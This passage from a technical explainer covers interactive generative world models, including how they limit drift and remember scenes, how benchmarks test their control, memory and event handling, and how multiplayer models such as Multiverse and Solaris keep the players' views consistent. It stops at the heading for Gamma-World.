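Genie 1 comes closest of these systems to learning from data alone, because it was trained without any record of actions. But Bruce and colleagues still selected the videos by keyword, and they chose a small codebook partly so that people could play with the model.

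MIRA and Agora-1 depended more on existing games. For MIRA, Hu and colleagues also needed a plug-in inside Rocket League to record the actions in sync with the video.

Agora-1 had the most help because it learned from the game's internal records, so it didn't have to infer from pixels that there were separate players. Such records can also reduce confounding because they can include things the camera misses, such as a wall hidden by fog. But Cameron describes the current state model as relatively simple. Real places have no such records, so the experiments by Garrido and colleagues are a better guide to them. Their world model learned from video without action labels, and only the small controller needed labelled recordings.

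## How does a generated world keep running and keep its contents?

At 24 frames per second, a world model has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, and two minutes of play contain 2,880 frames. If each frame independently had a 99.9% chance of keeping the world correct, the chance of the whole two minutes staying correct would be 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 6%. Raising that to 90% would require an error rate of about one in 27,000 frames.

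Real errors depend on one another, because a mistake stays in the model's input and makes related mistakes more likely. Once a blue door has turned green, the following frames will probably keep it green. A slight blur, however, can disappear if the model has learned to correct it. Errors also cluster at difficult moments, such as when a user turns round and the model has to reproduce everything behind them. The model has fewer chances to contradict itself while the user walks straight down a corridor. The 6% is therefore not a forecast for any real system, but it shows that even a low error rate can spoil a long run.

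Speed, drift and memory are hard to treat separately because cleaning a frame more carefully and consulting more of the past both take time from the same 42 milliseconds available for each frame. Tencent's *WorldPlay* describes the resulting trade-off, in which generators fast enough to feel interactive tend to forget and drift, while those that remember well are too slow to play.

### Training on imperfect history

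In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each frame from clean recorded frames. During play, it continues from its own frames instead, and researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the model draws a brick wall slightly too smooth. The next prediction starts from a wall unlike any in the recordings, so it is less reliable and may smooth the bricks further. After a few hundred frames, the wall may be a flat red surface.

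Diffusion forcing trains a model to work with damaged context. It gives each frame its own random noise level, as Huang and colleagues did when they converted video generators. Because the earlier frames are often partly noisy, the network learns to use the information that remains in them.

Hu and colleagues compared teacher forcing with diffusion forcing on otherwise identical versions of MIRA. They used FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and FVD, which does the same for short clips; lower is better for both. Four seconds into a rollout, teacher forcing had an FID of 32.5 and an FVD of 944, compared with 10.7 and 163 for diffusion forcing. Over five minutes, FID stayed low and flat with diffusion forcing but was about ten times higher with teacher forcing.

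Random noise is only a rough substitute for the errors a model makes. Noise looks like grain spread over the picture, whereas a model's error may be a sharp but wrong detail, such as a green door. Self forcing trains the model on its real errors by having it generate a stretch of video from its own frames, as it does in play, and learn from the result. This stretch soon differs from any recording, so there is no correct frame to compare it with, and a slower teacher model usually supplies the correction.

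Self forcing makes training take much more computing resources, because developers have to run the generator throughout training and store or recompute its intermediate results to trace how early frames affected later ones. A teacher that evaluates only a short clip also can't correct a mistake that becomes visible a minute later. Savva and colleagues developed a variant for Solaris that needs less memory, which lets the teacher evaluate longer stretches.

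*AlayaWorld* (2026), an open-source framework for playable worlds, collects the errors that build up during rollouts in an error bank and adds them to clean training data. It adds them to both the history the model receives as input and the new segment the model has to generate. This trains the model to continue from a flawed history and to repair flaws as they appear. The published evidence consists of example videos of up to a minute, so it is unclear how much the error bank contributes.

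The latent space also affects drift. MIRA's encoder is built on DINOv3, a network that had learned general visual features from other images. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with an encoder trained from scratch, the reconstructed frames had more accurate pixels, but FID drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. They think DINOv3 reduces drift by giving similar situations similar latents, so that a slightly wrong prediction still describes a possible scene and the next prediction can absorb the error.

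### Producing each frame in time

Distillation cuts the number of cleaning steps. Many systems use a slow teacher model and a fast student, but MIRA learns from its own smaller steps. Let s measure progress from pure noise (0) to a clean latent (1), and let v(z, s, h) be the network's estimate of the average direction towards the clean latent over a step of length h, starting from the noisy latent z. Training pushes one step of length 2h to match two steps of length h:

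v(z, s, 2h) ≈ ½ [ v(z, s, h) + v(z′, s + h, h) ],  with z′ = z + h · v(z, s, h)

Here z′ is the point that the first short step reaches. The model also learns to make each short step match two even shorter ones, so one long step can eventually replace many. Hu and colleagues report that one or two steps match the quality of many, and that the distilled model beat the ordinary one at every number of steps they tried.

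*AlayaWorld*, which uses four steps, warns that cutting the number of steps aggressively can weaken motion and reduce variety. A loss of variety could be hard to notice in a world model. If a creature in Minecraft could plausibly turn left or right, a distilled model might always make it turn left, and each clip would still look fine. Distillation can also damage memory if the student learns from shorter histories than the teacher does. *WorldPlay* addresses this by matching the memory available to both.

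Caching also saves time, by reusing earlier computation. In attention, each patch of a past frame supplies two sets of numbers, called keys and values. The keys determine how relevant the patch is to other patches, and the values carry the information those patches take from it. The model stores the keys and values of past frames, so it does new work only for the new frame. MIRA keeps the latest 20 latents, or two seconds of play, and drops the oldest when it adds a new one, so the computation per frame stays the same however long the session lasts. Including decoding, one prediction takes about 70 milliseconds and yields two frames. That is 35 milliseconds per frame, within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames per second.

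The fixed window discards everything older than two seconds. The cache of stored keys and values can also be out of date after the user changes the prompt. If the user asks for snow, the cache still reflects the earlier prompt and can delay the snow. *AlayaWorld* describes a system called LongLive that solves this by recomputing the cache from the new prompt and the frames already generated.

Even with these savings, a general-purpose model needs a lot of hardware. WorldPlay2, released in October 2026 as the successor to WorldPlay, turns a picture and a short text into a world the user can walk through and change with typed instructions. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, it runs at 16 frames per second on eight Nvidia H20 cards, and a browser version runs at about 17 on four B200 cards. It is built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator. MIRA, which covers only one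 game, has 5 billion parameters and needs one B200.

Other developers report higher speeds or the use of less hardware. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents a model that runs at interactive speed on one H100 card. Gao (2026) reports that the distilled version of LingBot-World 2.0 can produce 720p video at 60 frames per second, which leaves under 17 milliseconds per frame.

### Stable pictures and unstable worlds

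Several recent models can run for a long time without the picture falling apart. MIRA has the most careful measurements. Hu and colleagues tracked its image quality, using FID, for up to five minutes, and it held steady throughout. Those measurements come from smaller, single-player versions of the model. They also saw rollouts continue for hours without collapse. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's DreamDojo, a world model for robot training, stayed stable for over a minute at 10 frames per second. Gao says LingBot-World 2.0 can run indefinitely with consistent quality. Runway says that sessions in GWM Worlds 2 have no preset length, but that doesn't show that the picture stays stable.

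A steady FID shows that the frames, as a group, still look like real frames, but not that they belong to the same world. The Rocket League recordings cover three arenas equally, so a model that jumped to a different arena every ten seconds could keep a low FID if it used all three equally often.

MIRA's actual errors are subtler, because any one frame would look normal to a viewer who had missed the previous few seconds. In one five-second stretch, the match clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. The score sometimes fails to update correctly after a goal, and the replay never shows the goal that the players just scored. A ball that nobody has touched for a while tends to start rolling towards a goal.

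Hu and colleagues trace most of MIRA's failures to its short context and to events that are rare in the training data. A longer context would help with the replay, which has to show something that happened several seconds ago. It would probably help less with the clock, which stays on screen the whole time, or with the ball. The bots almost never leave the ball alone, so the training data contains few examples of one at rest.

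### What happens outside the context window

A user can also expose errors by looking away. Suppose the model generating the living room from earlier has a context window of two seconds. Ben looks at the blue door, turns to the window for three seconds, and turns back. The door is no longer in any of the model's input frames, so the model can only generate something that would suit the rest of the room, such as a white door or a bookcase. It could still generate a blue door, but nothing in the input makes that more likely. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that a model without memory can produce details that are plausible but inconsistent with what came before. In single-player versions of MIRA, for example, a car that stays out of view for longer than the context window is often gone when the camera returns.

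The door is the easiest part of the room to preserve because it doesn't change. If Ben switches on a lamp before he turns away, it should still be on when he looks back, even though most earlier frames show it off. *WorldFoundry* (2026), which provides common software for running different world models, argues that tests should distinguish memory of a scene's appearance from memory of changes caused by actions. The cat on the rug is harder still because it should have moved while Ben was looking out of the window, so no past frame shows where it is now. The model has to estimate a plausible position from where the cat was heading and how much time has passed.

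### Keeping more frames, or fetching the right ones

The simplest remedy is a longer context. *Echo-Memory* (King, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by changing a video model's memory while keeping the rest of the design and training the same. In the hardest test, the camera turns 45 degrees away from a scene containing a distinctive object, then turns back. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then scores how well the video has preserved the object and scene, on a scale from 0 to 100.

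| What the model can consult | Score on return |
|---|---|
| 1 frame, from the start of the current segment | 12 |
| 5 frames | 51 |
| 20 frames | 59 |
| Frames with learned weights for their importance | 22 |
| Frames compressed in time by a factor of 4 | 43 |
| Frames both compressed and weighted | 9 |
| A compact spatial summary of the scene | 6 |
| A running summary, loosely attached to the network | 35 |
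| A running summary, built into the network | 69 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few extra frames. The model has to process the whole context to generate each new frame, so a longer context requires more computation. At MIRA's ten latents per second, a two-minute context would take 1,200 latents instead of 20.

Retrieval keeps a large store of past frames but puts only a few of them in the context. The system saves each frame with the position and direction of the camera. When Ben turns back, it finds the stored frames that overlap with his new view, which show the blue door, and gives them to the model. *ReWorld* (2026) indexes past views by camera position in this way while keeping the active cache at a fixed size. It also leaves gaps in the history during training, so that the model learns to work from an incomplete past. Revisited places stayed recognisable long after a sliding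 window of recent frames would have dropped them.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on LingBot-World 2.0 without retraining it. The model received its full history, only recent frames, or recent frames plus retrieved older frames that matched the current view. Retrieval beat recent frames alone on all eleven measures of memory and beat the full history on eight. The full history was better for the appearance and shape of objects and for the visible surroundings. Generating a video took an average of 322 seconds with the full history, 260 with recent frames only and 263 with retrieval.

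Retrieval works well for the door. For the lamp, the store may contain views from both before and after Ben switched it on, and the model can't determine from camera position alone which is current, so some systems also save the time of each frame. For the cat, a retrieved frame shows only where it used to be, and a model that copies the frame will put the cat back there. But in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, retrieval also improved scores on events that should continue out of view, which suggests that the model sometimes uses an old frame as a starting point instead of copying it.

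Memory can't make up for drift, because the stored frames come from the model and contain its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had nine models turn the camera away and back three times, in clips of roughly 20 to 35 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for an object's appearance fell by 0.23 between the first return and the third. The camera also returned less accurately each time, which accounts for part of the decline, but scores for the surroundings fell even in runs where the camera left and returned properly. This is probably because each return becomes part of the history used to generate the next, so if a door comes back slightly wrong, the model bases its next version on that door.

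### Compressed memory

Compression, which WorldPlay2 uses, reduces many past frames to a smaller set of numbers. According to DonanımHaber, WorldPlay2 turns earlier frames into compact memory tokens and uses these instead of processing every old frame at full resolution. This reduces the computation needed for each new frame and helps places look the same when the user returns. DonanımHaber gives no figures for how well it works.

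King and colleagues' results show that compression can succeed or fail depending on what it discards. Shortening the history by a factor of four still scored 43. Adding learned weights to the shortened history lowered the score to 9, worse than using a single frame. King and colleagues suggest that the shortening removed evidence before the weights could select the useful views.

The compact spatial summary scored only 6, although it was among the best at following recorded camera paths. When King and colleagues stored the summary but withheld it from the part of the network that generates frames, the score rose to 15.5, so the generator had evidently been making little use of it. Giving the generator a separate way to read the summary raised the score only to 17, so the summary probably also lacked the necessary detail.

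A running summary that the network updates as it generates and can't bypass scored highest, at 69. It beat 20 full frames on this test, but its pixels were less accurate when it reproduced recorded camera paths. A running summary should also work for the lamp, since each update can replace old information with new. King and colleagues did not test this, because nothing in their scenes was supposed to change. They trained every version on one dataset for only 5,000 steps, so the ranking might be different at a larger scale. The comparison did not include WorldPlay2's memory tokens, which may perform differently from any of these methods.

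### A stored 3D map

A 3D map stores the shape of the scene. *AlayaWorld* estimates how far away each pixel in a frame is and places it at the corresponding point in space. When the user moves, the system draws the stored points from the new camera position, which gives a rough picture with holes where the camera had not looked before. The video model uses this picture as a guide, fills the holes and adds movement.

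The map works better than retrieved frames when Ben returns to the door from a new angle, because it shows directly where the door should appear. But an error in estimating distance can put part of the door in the wrong place. Like a static 3D scene, the map would also leave the cat frozen where the camera last saw it. *AlayaWorld* therefore adds a compressed history of recent frames, which contains information about motion. This may be enough if the cat leaves the view briefly, but the map itself still doesn't track where the cat has gone.

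World Labs designed RTFM to work without an explicit 3D model. The company says that users can interact with it forever and that it will never forget the world. This claim is much stronger than the published tests of other models support, and World Labs backs it with demonstrations in its announcement.

### A separate record of state

The remaining option is to store facts about the world instead of views of it. *PlayGen2* (2026) uses one network, a world-state model, to predict what happens and another, a neural renderer, to turn the result into pictures. A persistent memory between them holds the 3D geometry and a record for each creature or object. At each step, the world-state model reads a fixed-size region around the player, updates it in response to the player's action, and writes the changes back.

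With a record like this, a single entry stores the fact that the lamp is on, so the system doesn't have to infer it from old frames that disagree. The system also never feeds generated frames back into the world-state model, so a blurred or badly drawn frame can't corrupt the record. The world-state model can still make mistakes, and these will persist as reliably as correct facts.

The main drawback is the training data. *PlayGen2* learns from a game engine's internal records, as does Odyssey's Agora-1, which keeps one explicit state for several players. Real places have no such records. The record also contains only the kinds of fact its designers chose to include. If nothing in it represents scratches on a table, a scratch could vanish when the user looks away.

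Storing a record of a creature doesn't by itself keep the creature changing while the player is away. *PlayGen2* keeps the records of creatures outside the region around the player, so they don't vanish. But its world-state model processes only that region, so a creature outside it presumably stays as it was until the player comes near again.

### Changes that nobody sees

Liu and colleagues point out that even models with moving objects often advance only the part of the world in view. A few newer systems, such as LiveWorld, are designed to continue events out of view. This is hard to test because a model can appear consistent by doing very little. *MemoBench* (2026), which tests whether objects reappear after leaving the view, found that no model scored above 0.6. It also found that models without camera controls had inflated consistency scores because their video was almost motionless.

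Zhou and colleagues tested 60 events that should begin in view, continue while the camera is turned away, and show the right result when the camera turns back. The table compares scores for these events with scores for objects that should stay the same, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Appearance of unchanged objects | Events that continue out of view |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | 0.88 | 0.29 |
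| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| YUME | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| LingBot-World | 0.45 | 0.81 |

WorldPlay was the best of nine models on every measure of unchanged content but among the worst on events. Its main weakness in this test was starting events, rather than remembering them once they left the view. An event that never visibly starts gets zero for everything that follows, and WorldPlay started only 32% of events. Dividing its overall score by that share gives about 0.93 for the events that did start, though those may have been the easier ones. WorldPlay may start so few events because a model that relies heavily on past frames also resists changes in full view. Zhou and colleagues did not test WorldPlay2, which its developers designed to follow typed instructions for new events while preserving the rest of the scene.

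Simulating every unseen part of a world would take time the model needs to generate the next frame. Conventional games face the same problem, and Minecraft stops updating regions that are far enough from any player. Waiting until the user returns, and then generating a result that fits the time that has passed, needs less computation. While Ben looks out of the window, the model doesn't need to simulate each of the cat's steps, as long as the cat has moved a believable distance across the rug when he turns back.

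## How is a world built for one user tested?

A tester can check four things about the living room described earlier: whether its pictures look real, whether the view turns when Ben presses a key, whether the blue door is still there when he turns back, and whether the lamp lights when he switches it on. The later checks reveal more about a model but are harder to automate.

### Picture quality

FID and FVD, the measures used earlier to track drift, both start with a pretrained network that turns each picture (for FID) or clip (for FVD) into a list of numbers called features. These describe things like texture, shape and, for clips, motion. Software treats the features of the real collection and those of the generated one as two bell-shaped distributions and computes the Fréchet distance d between them:

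d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated collections. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the one feature is how fast the view turns. In the recordings, players turn left in half of the clips (−10) and right in the other half (+10), so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. One model turns left or right at random, whichever key is pressed, but at the correct speed. Its average and standard deviation are also 0 and 10, so its distance is 0. A second model always turns the way the player commanded, but at a speed of 8. Its standard deviation is 8, so d² is (10 − 8)² = 4 and its distance is 2, a worse score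 than that of the model that turns at random.

The real measures use many more features, but they never compare a clip with the key presses that produced it. Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to FID and FVD in *WBench*. Their benchmark grades pictures in other ways, such as with networks that predict people's ratings, but good pictures still didn't mean good control, with a correlation of −0.12 between video quality and navigation across 20 models. In *WorldMark*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that Yume 1.5 had the best-looking pictures of ten models in photographic first-person scenes but was the worst at moving in the commanded direction. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which covers 14 models, also reports a trade-off between picture quality and control.

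### Does the view follow the keys?

To measure how well a model follows commands, researchers often estimate the camera's path from the generated frames and compare it with the path the commands should have produced. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects slide across the picture faster than distant ones. Software can use many such shifts to estimate where the camera was in each frame.

The video alone doesn't determine the scale of the camera's path, because a small step through a doll's house can look the same as a full stride through a real one. The same key press also moves the camera different distances in different models. Many tests therefore rescale the recovered path to fit the commanded one as closely as possible before measuring the error.

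Suppose Ben holds down W for four steps, each of which should move the camera forward by one unit. The model moves it one unit in each of the first two steps and 1.5 units in each of the last two. Scaling the model's positions by 0.84 gives the best fit to the correct ones.

| Step | Commanded position | Recovered position | After rescaling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
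| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.20 | 0.20 |

The average error is about 0.19 units, less than 5% of the path, so the model seems to follow commands well. Rescaling also puts the largest error at step 2, before anything went wrong.

*StrideWorld* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids rescaling by measuring how far each command moves the camera in a model's first four steps and using this stride to predict where later steps should lead. In Ben's case, a stride measured over the first two steps would show that the camera ended 25% too far forward. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on rendered videos in which the pace grew by half. With both set to raise a false alarm on 5% of correct videos, the rescaled error caught 43% of the faulty ones and the stride method caught 94%.

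They then tested 15 open models on 54,600 videos. Most kept a steady pace while a single command was held, but combining commands was much harder. HY-World 2.0 ended 84% of its routes within one stride of the predicted position, and Lyra 2.0 ended 76% of its routes that close. Most of the others did so on less than a quarter of their routes, often because the camera stalled when the command changed. Both leading models scale their movements by the estimated depth of the scene, which probably helps the steps add up correctly.

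Xu and colleagues measure how the picture moves after each command, since a path error doesn't show what a player would notice. They score whether the picture moves in the right direction, whether it moves only in that direction, how soon it responds and how steadily it continues. In photographic first-person scenes, eight of the ten models scored above 88 out of 100 for direction of movement, but their scores for steadiness ranged from 32 to 87. HY-GameCraft 1.0 scored 89 for the direction of its movements and 3 for the direction of its turns. These tests time the response within the video, so they don't include the wait while the model computes each frame.

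Camera paths also can't show whether a car boosted or jumped. The paper on MIRA, *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), uses a separate network, a probe, to identify the player's actions from the video. It divides the probe's accuracy on generated clips by its accuracy on real clips that have passed through the model's encoder and decoder. If these were 0.72 and 0.90, the ratio would be 0.8, which would mean that the generated clips show the actions less clearly than the real ones do.

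### Leaving and coming back

In a return test, the camera leaves a place and comes back, and software compares the two views. As the MemoBench results showed, a model can score well by barely moving the camera, because the blue door then stays in view.

Ying and colleagues therefore report a second score, which they lower when the picture hardly changes in between. This correction reduced LingBot-World's score from 92.7 to 67.1 out of 100, but HY-World 1.5's only from 90.6 to 84.9.

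Models seem to need little memory to do well even on the corrected score. WBench includes ordinary video generators, such as Wan 2.7, which Ying and colleagues run one clip at a time. Each clip starts from the last frame of the one before, and the generator has no other access to earlier clips. Yet these generators averaged 70.9, compared with 69.2 for world models controlled by camera path and 72.3 for those controlled by actions. Some of the original view may have stayed on screen, or a new view of a similar room may have received partial credit.

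Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by comparing the return with other pairs of frames from the same video. If R is the similarity between the first view and the return, B the similarity of two frames equally far apart in time that don't show a return, and S the similarity of two frames close together, their score is

(R − B) / (S − B)

Suppose an almost motionless video has R = 0.90, B = 0.88 and S = 0.95. Its score is 0.02 / 0.07, or 0.29. A video with a real turn might have R = 0.80, B = 0.50 and S = 0.90. It scores higher, at 0.75, even though its return is less similar to the first view. Across seven models and 300 test cases, this score depended much less on the amount of motion than raw similarity did, and it correlated moderately with human judgments (0.55). DreamX-World-Memo came first, but the DreamX Team also built the benchmark.

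In a return test, a failure of control can also look like a failure of memory. In *MIND*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Matrix-Game 2.0 a command to move left and then one to move right. It stayed still during the first command and ended up far to the right of where it started, so its last view should not have matched its first. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by matching frames after equal movement on the way out and back, and by skipping stretches where the model didn't follow the command.

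*SceneMemBench* (2026), a return benchmark, has two versions of each test. In one, the model receives a correct recording of everything before the return and generates only the return. In the other, it generates the whole trip. A model that passes only the first version can use a correct recording but loses track of the scene when it has to rely on frames it generated itself.

### Does the world respond to events?

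Wu and colleagues warn that a system that only stores old views passes a return test even when the world should have changed. Ben's lamp needs a different test, such as one using the out-of-view events Zhou and colleagues used.

In WBench, a typed instruction might change the weather or make a helicopter appear. A vision-language model acting as judge, or VLM judge, checks whether anything changed, whether the requested event happened, whether it finished, whether the details were right, and whether anything strange appeared. Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0, both video generators run clip by clip, scored 84 and 81 out of 100, while the average was 63. Most of the interactive world models have no score on this test because they accept only movement commands, so the best results on events come from systems that users can't steer while a clip plays.

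Following an instruction is also easier than working out a consequence. *WorldExam* (2026) tested 20 models and concludes that a model that produces good pictures and follows explicit instructions doesn't necessarily produce a world that reacts by itself. Some actions should also fail. If Ben reaches for a lamp across the room, the lamp should stay off. Wu and colleagues point out that a simulator that turns failed actions into plausible successes would mislead anyone using it to train or test a robot.

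### What WBench, MIND and WorldMark found

| | WBench | MIND | WorldMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 289 cases with 1,058 turns of interaction | 250 videos recorded in Unreal Engine 5, with logged actions | 500 cases, from 100 images with five action sequences each |
| What it tests | Picture quality, match to the described setting, interaction, consistency, physics | Memory, control, adaptation to different step sizes | Four aspects of control, three of memory, picture quality |
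| Models | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Leaders | HY-World 1.5 (navigation), LingBot-World (consistency), Wan 2.7 (physics) | MIND-World in third person; mixed in first person | Matrix-Game 3.0 (direction of movement), AlayaWorld (direction of turns, memory on return) |
| Main weakness | Switching between first and third person: average 31, best 55 | Scenes change on return | Consistent geometry over a whole video: 34 to 76 |

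The WorldMark row for leaders refers to photographic scenes in first person.

No model leads on every benchmark, and the winner often depends on what the benchmark measures. Success on one command also doesn't predict success on a series of them. In WBench, navigation scores fell by 33 points between the first turn and the fourth and later turns, because errors in position accumulate. Scores for typed events fell by 13 points.

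MIND is the weakest basis for ranking models because it compares only two, Matrix-Game 2.0 and MIND-World, and Ye and colleagues built MIND-World themselves. Its most useful result may be that giving MIND-World a stretch of earlier video improved the model's memory but made its control less accurate. None of the three benchmarks directly tests whether two players see the same world. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question.

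### Watching and playing

In the first well-known test with people, in 2024, viewers watched short clips of the real DOOM next to clips from the GameNGen model and tried to pick the real one. They did only slightly better than chance.

*NeuralOS* (2025) extended this test to clips of 10 to 60 seconds, using a model that generates the screen of an Ubuntu computer. Viewers saw a real and a generated clip of the same user actions. When the researchers cropped out the bottom 10% of the screen, where flickering numbers could reveal which clip was generated, viewers' accuracy fell close to chance.

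Playing inside a world model gives very different results. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), a human player attempted 16 tasks inside several models of Minecraft. The tasks included building a wall, rowing a boat, and looking away from objects and back.

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 5 of 16 |
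| Oasis (small) | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 0 of 16 |

When the player placed a few blocks in the large Oasis model, it filled in big structures that the player had not built. The player could tell that this was wrong, but someone watching a clip might think the player was building quickly. Dreamer 4's developers ran this test themselves, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise score, but the gap between 14 and 5 is large.

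A viewing test is easier to pass than a playing test, partly because the viewer doesn't know what the player intended. The actions in a clip also usually come from ordinary recorded play, which resembles the training data. A player can do something unusual, repeat it, or turn round to check whether a block is still there. The tasks in Hafner and colleagues' test take hundreds of actions, so a model has more chances to fail than in a clip of a few seconds.

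If a turn goes too far, a player sees this and turns back a little, whereas an automated test with a fixed list of commands counts every later position as wrong. A person could therefore still use some of the models that drift in StrideWorld, and an agent that watches the screen could make the same corrections.

### How far can VLM judges be trusted?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use VLM judges. Ying and colleagues checked their automatic scores, including those from the judge, against the judgments of 400 people who compared pairs of videos. The automatic and human rankings of models had correlations of at least 0.94 on all ten aspects tested. But each ranking contained only four to six models, and averages over many videos can agree even if the judge is often wrong about individual clips. Ying and colleagues also caution that the judge may be less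 reliable for subtle physical effects.

A judge could also rank models correctly while scoring all of them too generously, so its scores are safer for comparing models than for deciding whether one meets a fixed standard. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures its judge's mistakes by running it on videos from the Unity game engine, where the correct answers are known, as well as on generated videos. WorldMark avoids VLM judges for scoring because their answers can vary between runs.

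### When the test resembles the training data

A model may score well because the test looks like its training data. Ye and colleagues trained MIND-World on 100 of MIND's videos and tested it on the other 150. A version trained on Minecraft struggled in the same scenes. Matrix-Game 2.0 was not trained on MIND's videos, so MIND-World's lead over it in third person may be partly due to that training.

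Unfamiliar scenes harm some abilities more than others. In WorldMark's first-person tests, all ten models were less consistent in stylised scenes, such as oil paintings, than in photographic ones. Scores for consistent geometry fell by 7 points on average, but scores for moving in the commanded direction fell by only 1.5. Hafner and colleagues found something similar in Minecraft, where a model trained without footage of the Nether, the game's underworld of lava and red rock, generated it poorly. After training on Nether videos with no record of the player's actions, the model could apply the controls it had learned in other parts of the game to the Nether.

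Training on material related to a test can also produce a real improvement. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned HY-World 1.5 on 112 rendered clips with exact camera movements, in scenes that shared no objects or routes with their benchmark. The model then stalled on 11% of routes, down from 72%, and the improvement held for test scenes captured in real places.

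## How can several users share one generated world?

Suppose Anna and Ben are now in the living room together, each with their own screen. Anna switches on the lamp. Ben is facing her, so the lamp must light up in his view at the same moment, seen from his angle. The cat must follow the same path across the rug in both views. A world model for two users takes in two streams of actions and produces two streams of pictures, which must show the same room.

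Two copies of a single-user model can't give two users a shared world, even if the copies start from matching pictures. If Anna turns on a lamp, it stays off in Ben's copy, which doesn't receive her key presses. Developers could send her key presses to both copies, but each copy would still generate some details at random, independently of the other. A cat might turn left on Anna's screen and right on Ben's, and if they both looked behind the sofa, they would probably see different things.

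For MIRA, Hu and colleagues write the task for P players as a single prediction:

p(z¹ₜ₊₁, …, zᴾₜ₊₁ | z¹, …, zᴾ, a¹, …, aᴾ)

The superscripts number the players. All the players' next latents are to the left of the bar, and all their latents and actions up to time t are to the right. Because this is one joint distribution, a single sample from it can determine which way the cat turns for every player. Earlier models of multiplayer games avoided the problem. WHAM, for example, learned from matches between two teams of four, but it takes one player's controls as input and treats the other seven players as part of the environment.

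In a shared world, the model may attribute a change to the wrong player, ignore one player's actions or mix up the effects of several players' actions, even when every picture looks fine. Two properties rule out these errors. Cross-view consistency means the players' views of the same place, object or event agree. Control isolation means Anna's input doesn't turn Ben's view or move his character.

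More players also create more situations to learn. MIRA has nine keys, so one player can hold down any of 2⁹ = 512 combinations at a given moment, and four players together have 512⁴, or about 69 billion. Cameron points out that as the number of players grows, recorded play covers a smaller share of the meaningful interactions, such as collisions and coordinated movement.

Researchers have tried two main designs. One predicts all the users' views together, so that the views can influence one another as the network generates them. The other keeps a single explicit record of the environment, called a shared world state, and generates every view from it.

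### Multiverse: two views in one picture

Multiverse, which a team called Enigma released in 2025, generates races on one track from the 2004 driving game Gran Turismo 4. It stacks the players' frames along the channel dimension. A colour picture normally has three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue, so stacking two gives six, and the network generates all six together.

This takes little more computation than generating one view, since the number of positions stays the same. But the numbers that share a position describe unrelated places. The middle of Anna's picture might show the lamp while the middle of Ben's shows the window, and the network has to distinguish them without separate patches for each player. The design also fixes the number of players, because a third player would need three more channels and therefore a different network.

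Savva and colleagues rebuilt this design on the network they used for Solaris. Over a long rollout, the second player's picture degraded severely and the first player's picture lost its texture. Characters also sometimes acted when nobody had pressed a key.

### Solaris: two players in one sequence

Solaris gives each player a separate set of patches and puts both sets into one long sequence, so attention can relate any patch in Anna's view to any patch in Ben's. The network adds a learned label, a list of numbers adjusted during training, to each player's patches to mark whose they are. Everything outside these attention layers, including the part of the network that takes in key presses, processes each player separately.

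Because the network generates both views at once, they can share random events. In one published example, rain starts on both screens at the same moment.

The training data has to show people, or at least bots, doing things together. Savva and colleagues built on software that had no way for bots to coordinate, so they added a channel for two bots to communicate. Their bots build houses and bridges, fight monsters or each other, and dig tunnels towards each other. The 12.64 million frames come from 9,240 such episodes, most of them between 6 and 26 seconds long. Each episode starts in a random place, and the software abandons it if a bot gets stuck.

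Training has four stages:

1. The team starts from Matrix-Game 2.0, a single-player model with controls only for walking and looking around. They train it on more than 2,000 hours of human Minecraft play, so that it also learns to dig, place blocks, attack and switch items.
2. They add the second player and train on the bots' recordings. In these first two stages, attention runs both forwards and backwards in time, as in a video generator.
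3. They take a copy of the model from halfway through the second stage, block its attention to later frames and train it with diffusion forcing. This copy can consult only the latest six latents, which cover 24 frames or 1.2 seconds.
4. They apply self forcing to this copy, the student, with the finished model from the second stage as its teacher.

The single-player stage turned out to be essential. A version without it duplicated players' bodies and drifted into an unrealistic underwater scene.

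The fourth stage required a new method because the teacher evaluates a longer stretch of video than fits in the student's context. Ordinary self forcing would keep a separate copy of the context for every new frame, even though neighbouring copies are nearly identical. For a stretch of 30 latents and a context of six, it would store intermediate results for about 30 × 6 = 180 latents.

Checkpointed Self Forcing generates the stretch once without keeping these results. It saves only the finished version of each latent and the noisy version from just before the last denoising step. It then repeats the last step for all latents in parallel, with a mask that lets each noisy latent use only the finished ones in its context. In the example, this takes 60 latents instead of 180, and the reduction grows with the length of the context.

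Solaris still has no lasting memory. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that when the players leave each other's view, the model loses track of what they share and their paths begin to diverge. Two opening frames specify the whole world, and the model keeps no record of it beyond the frames still in its context.

### Gamma-World: players at equal distances

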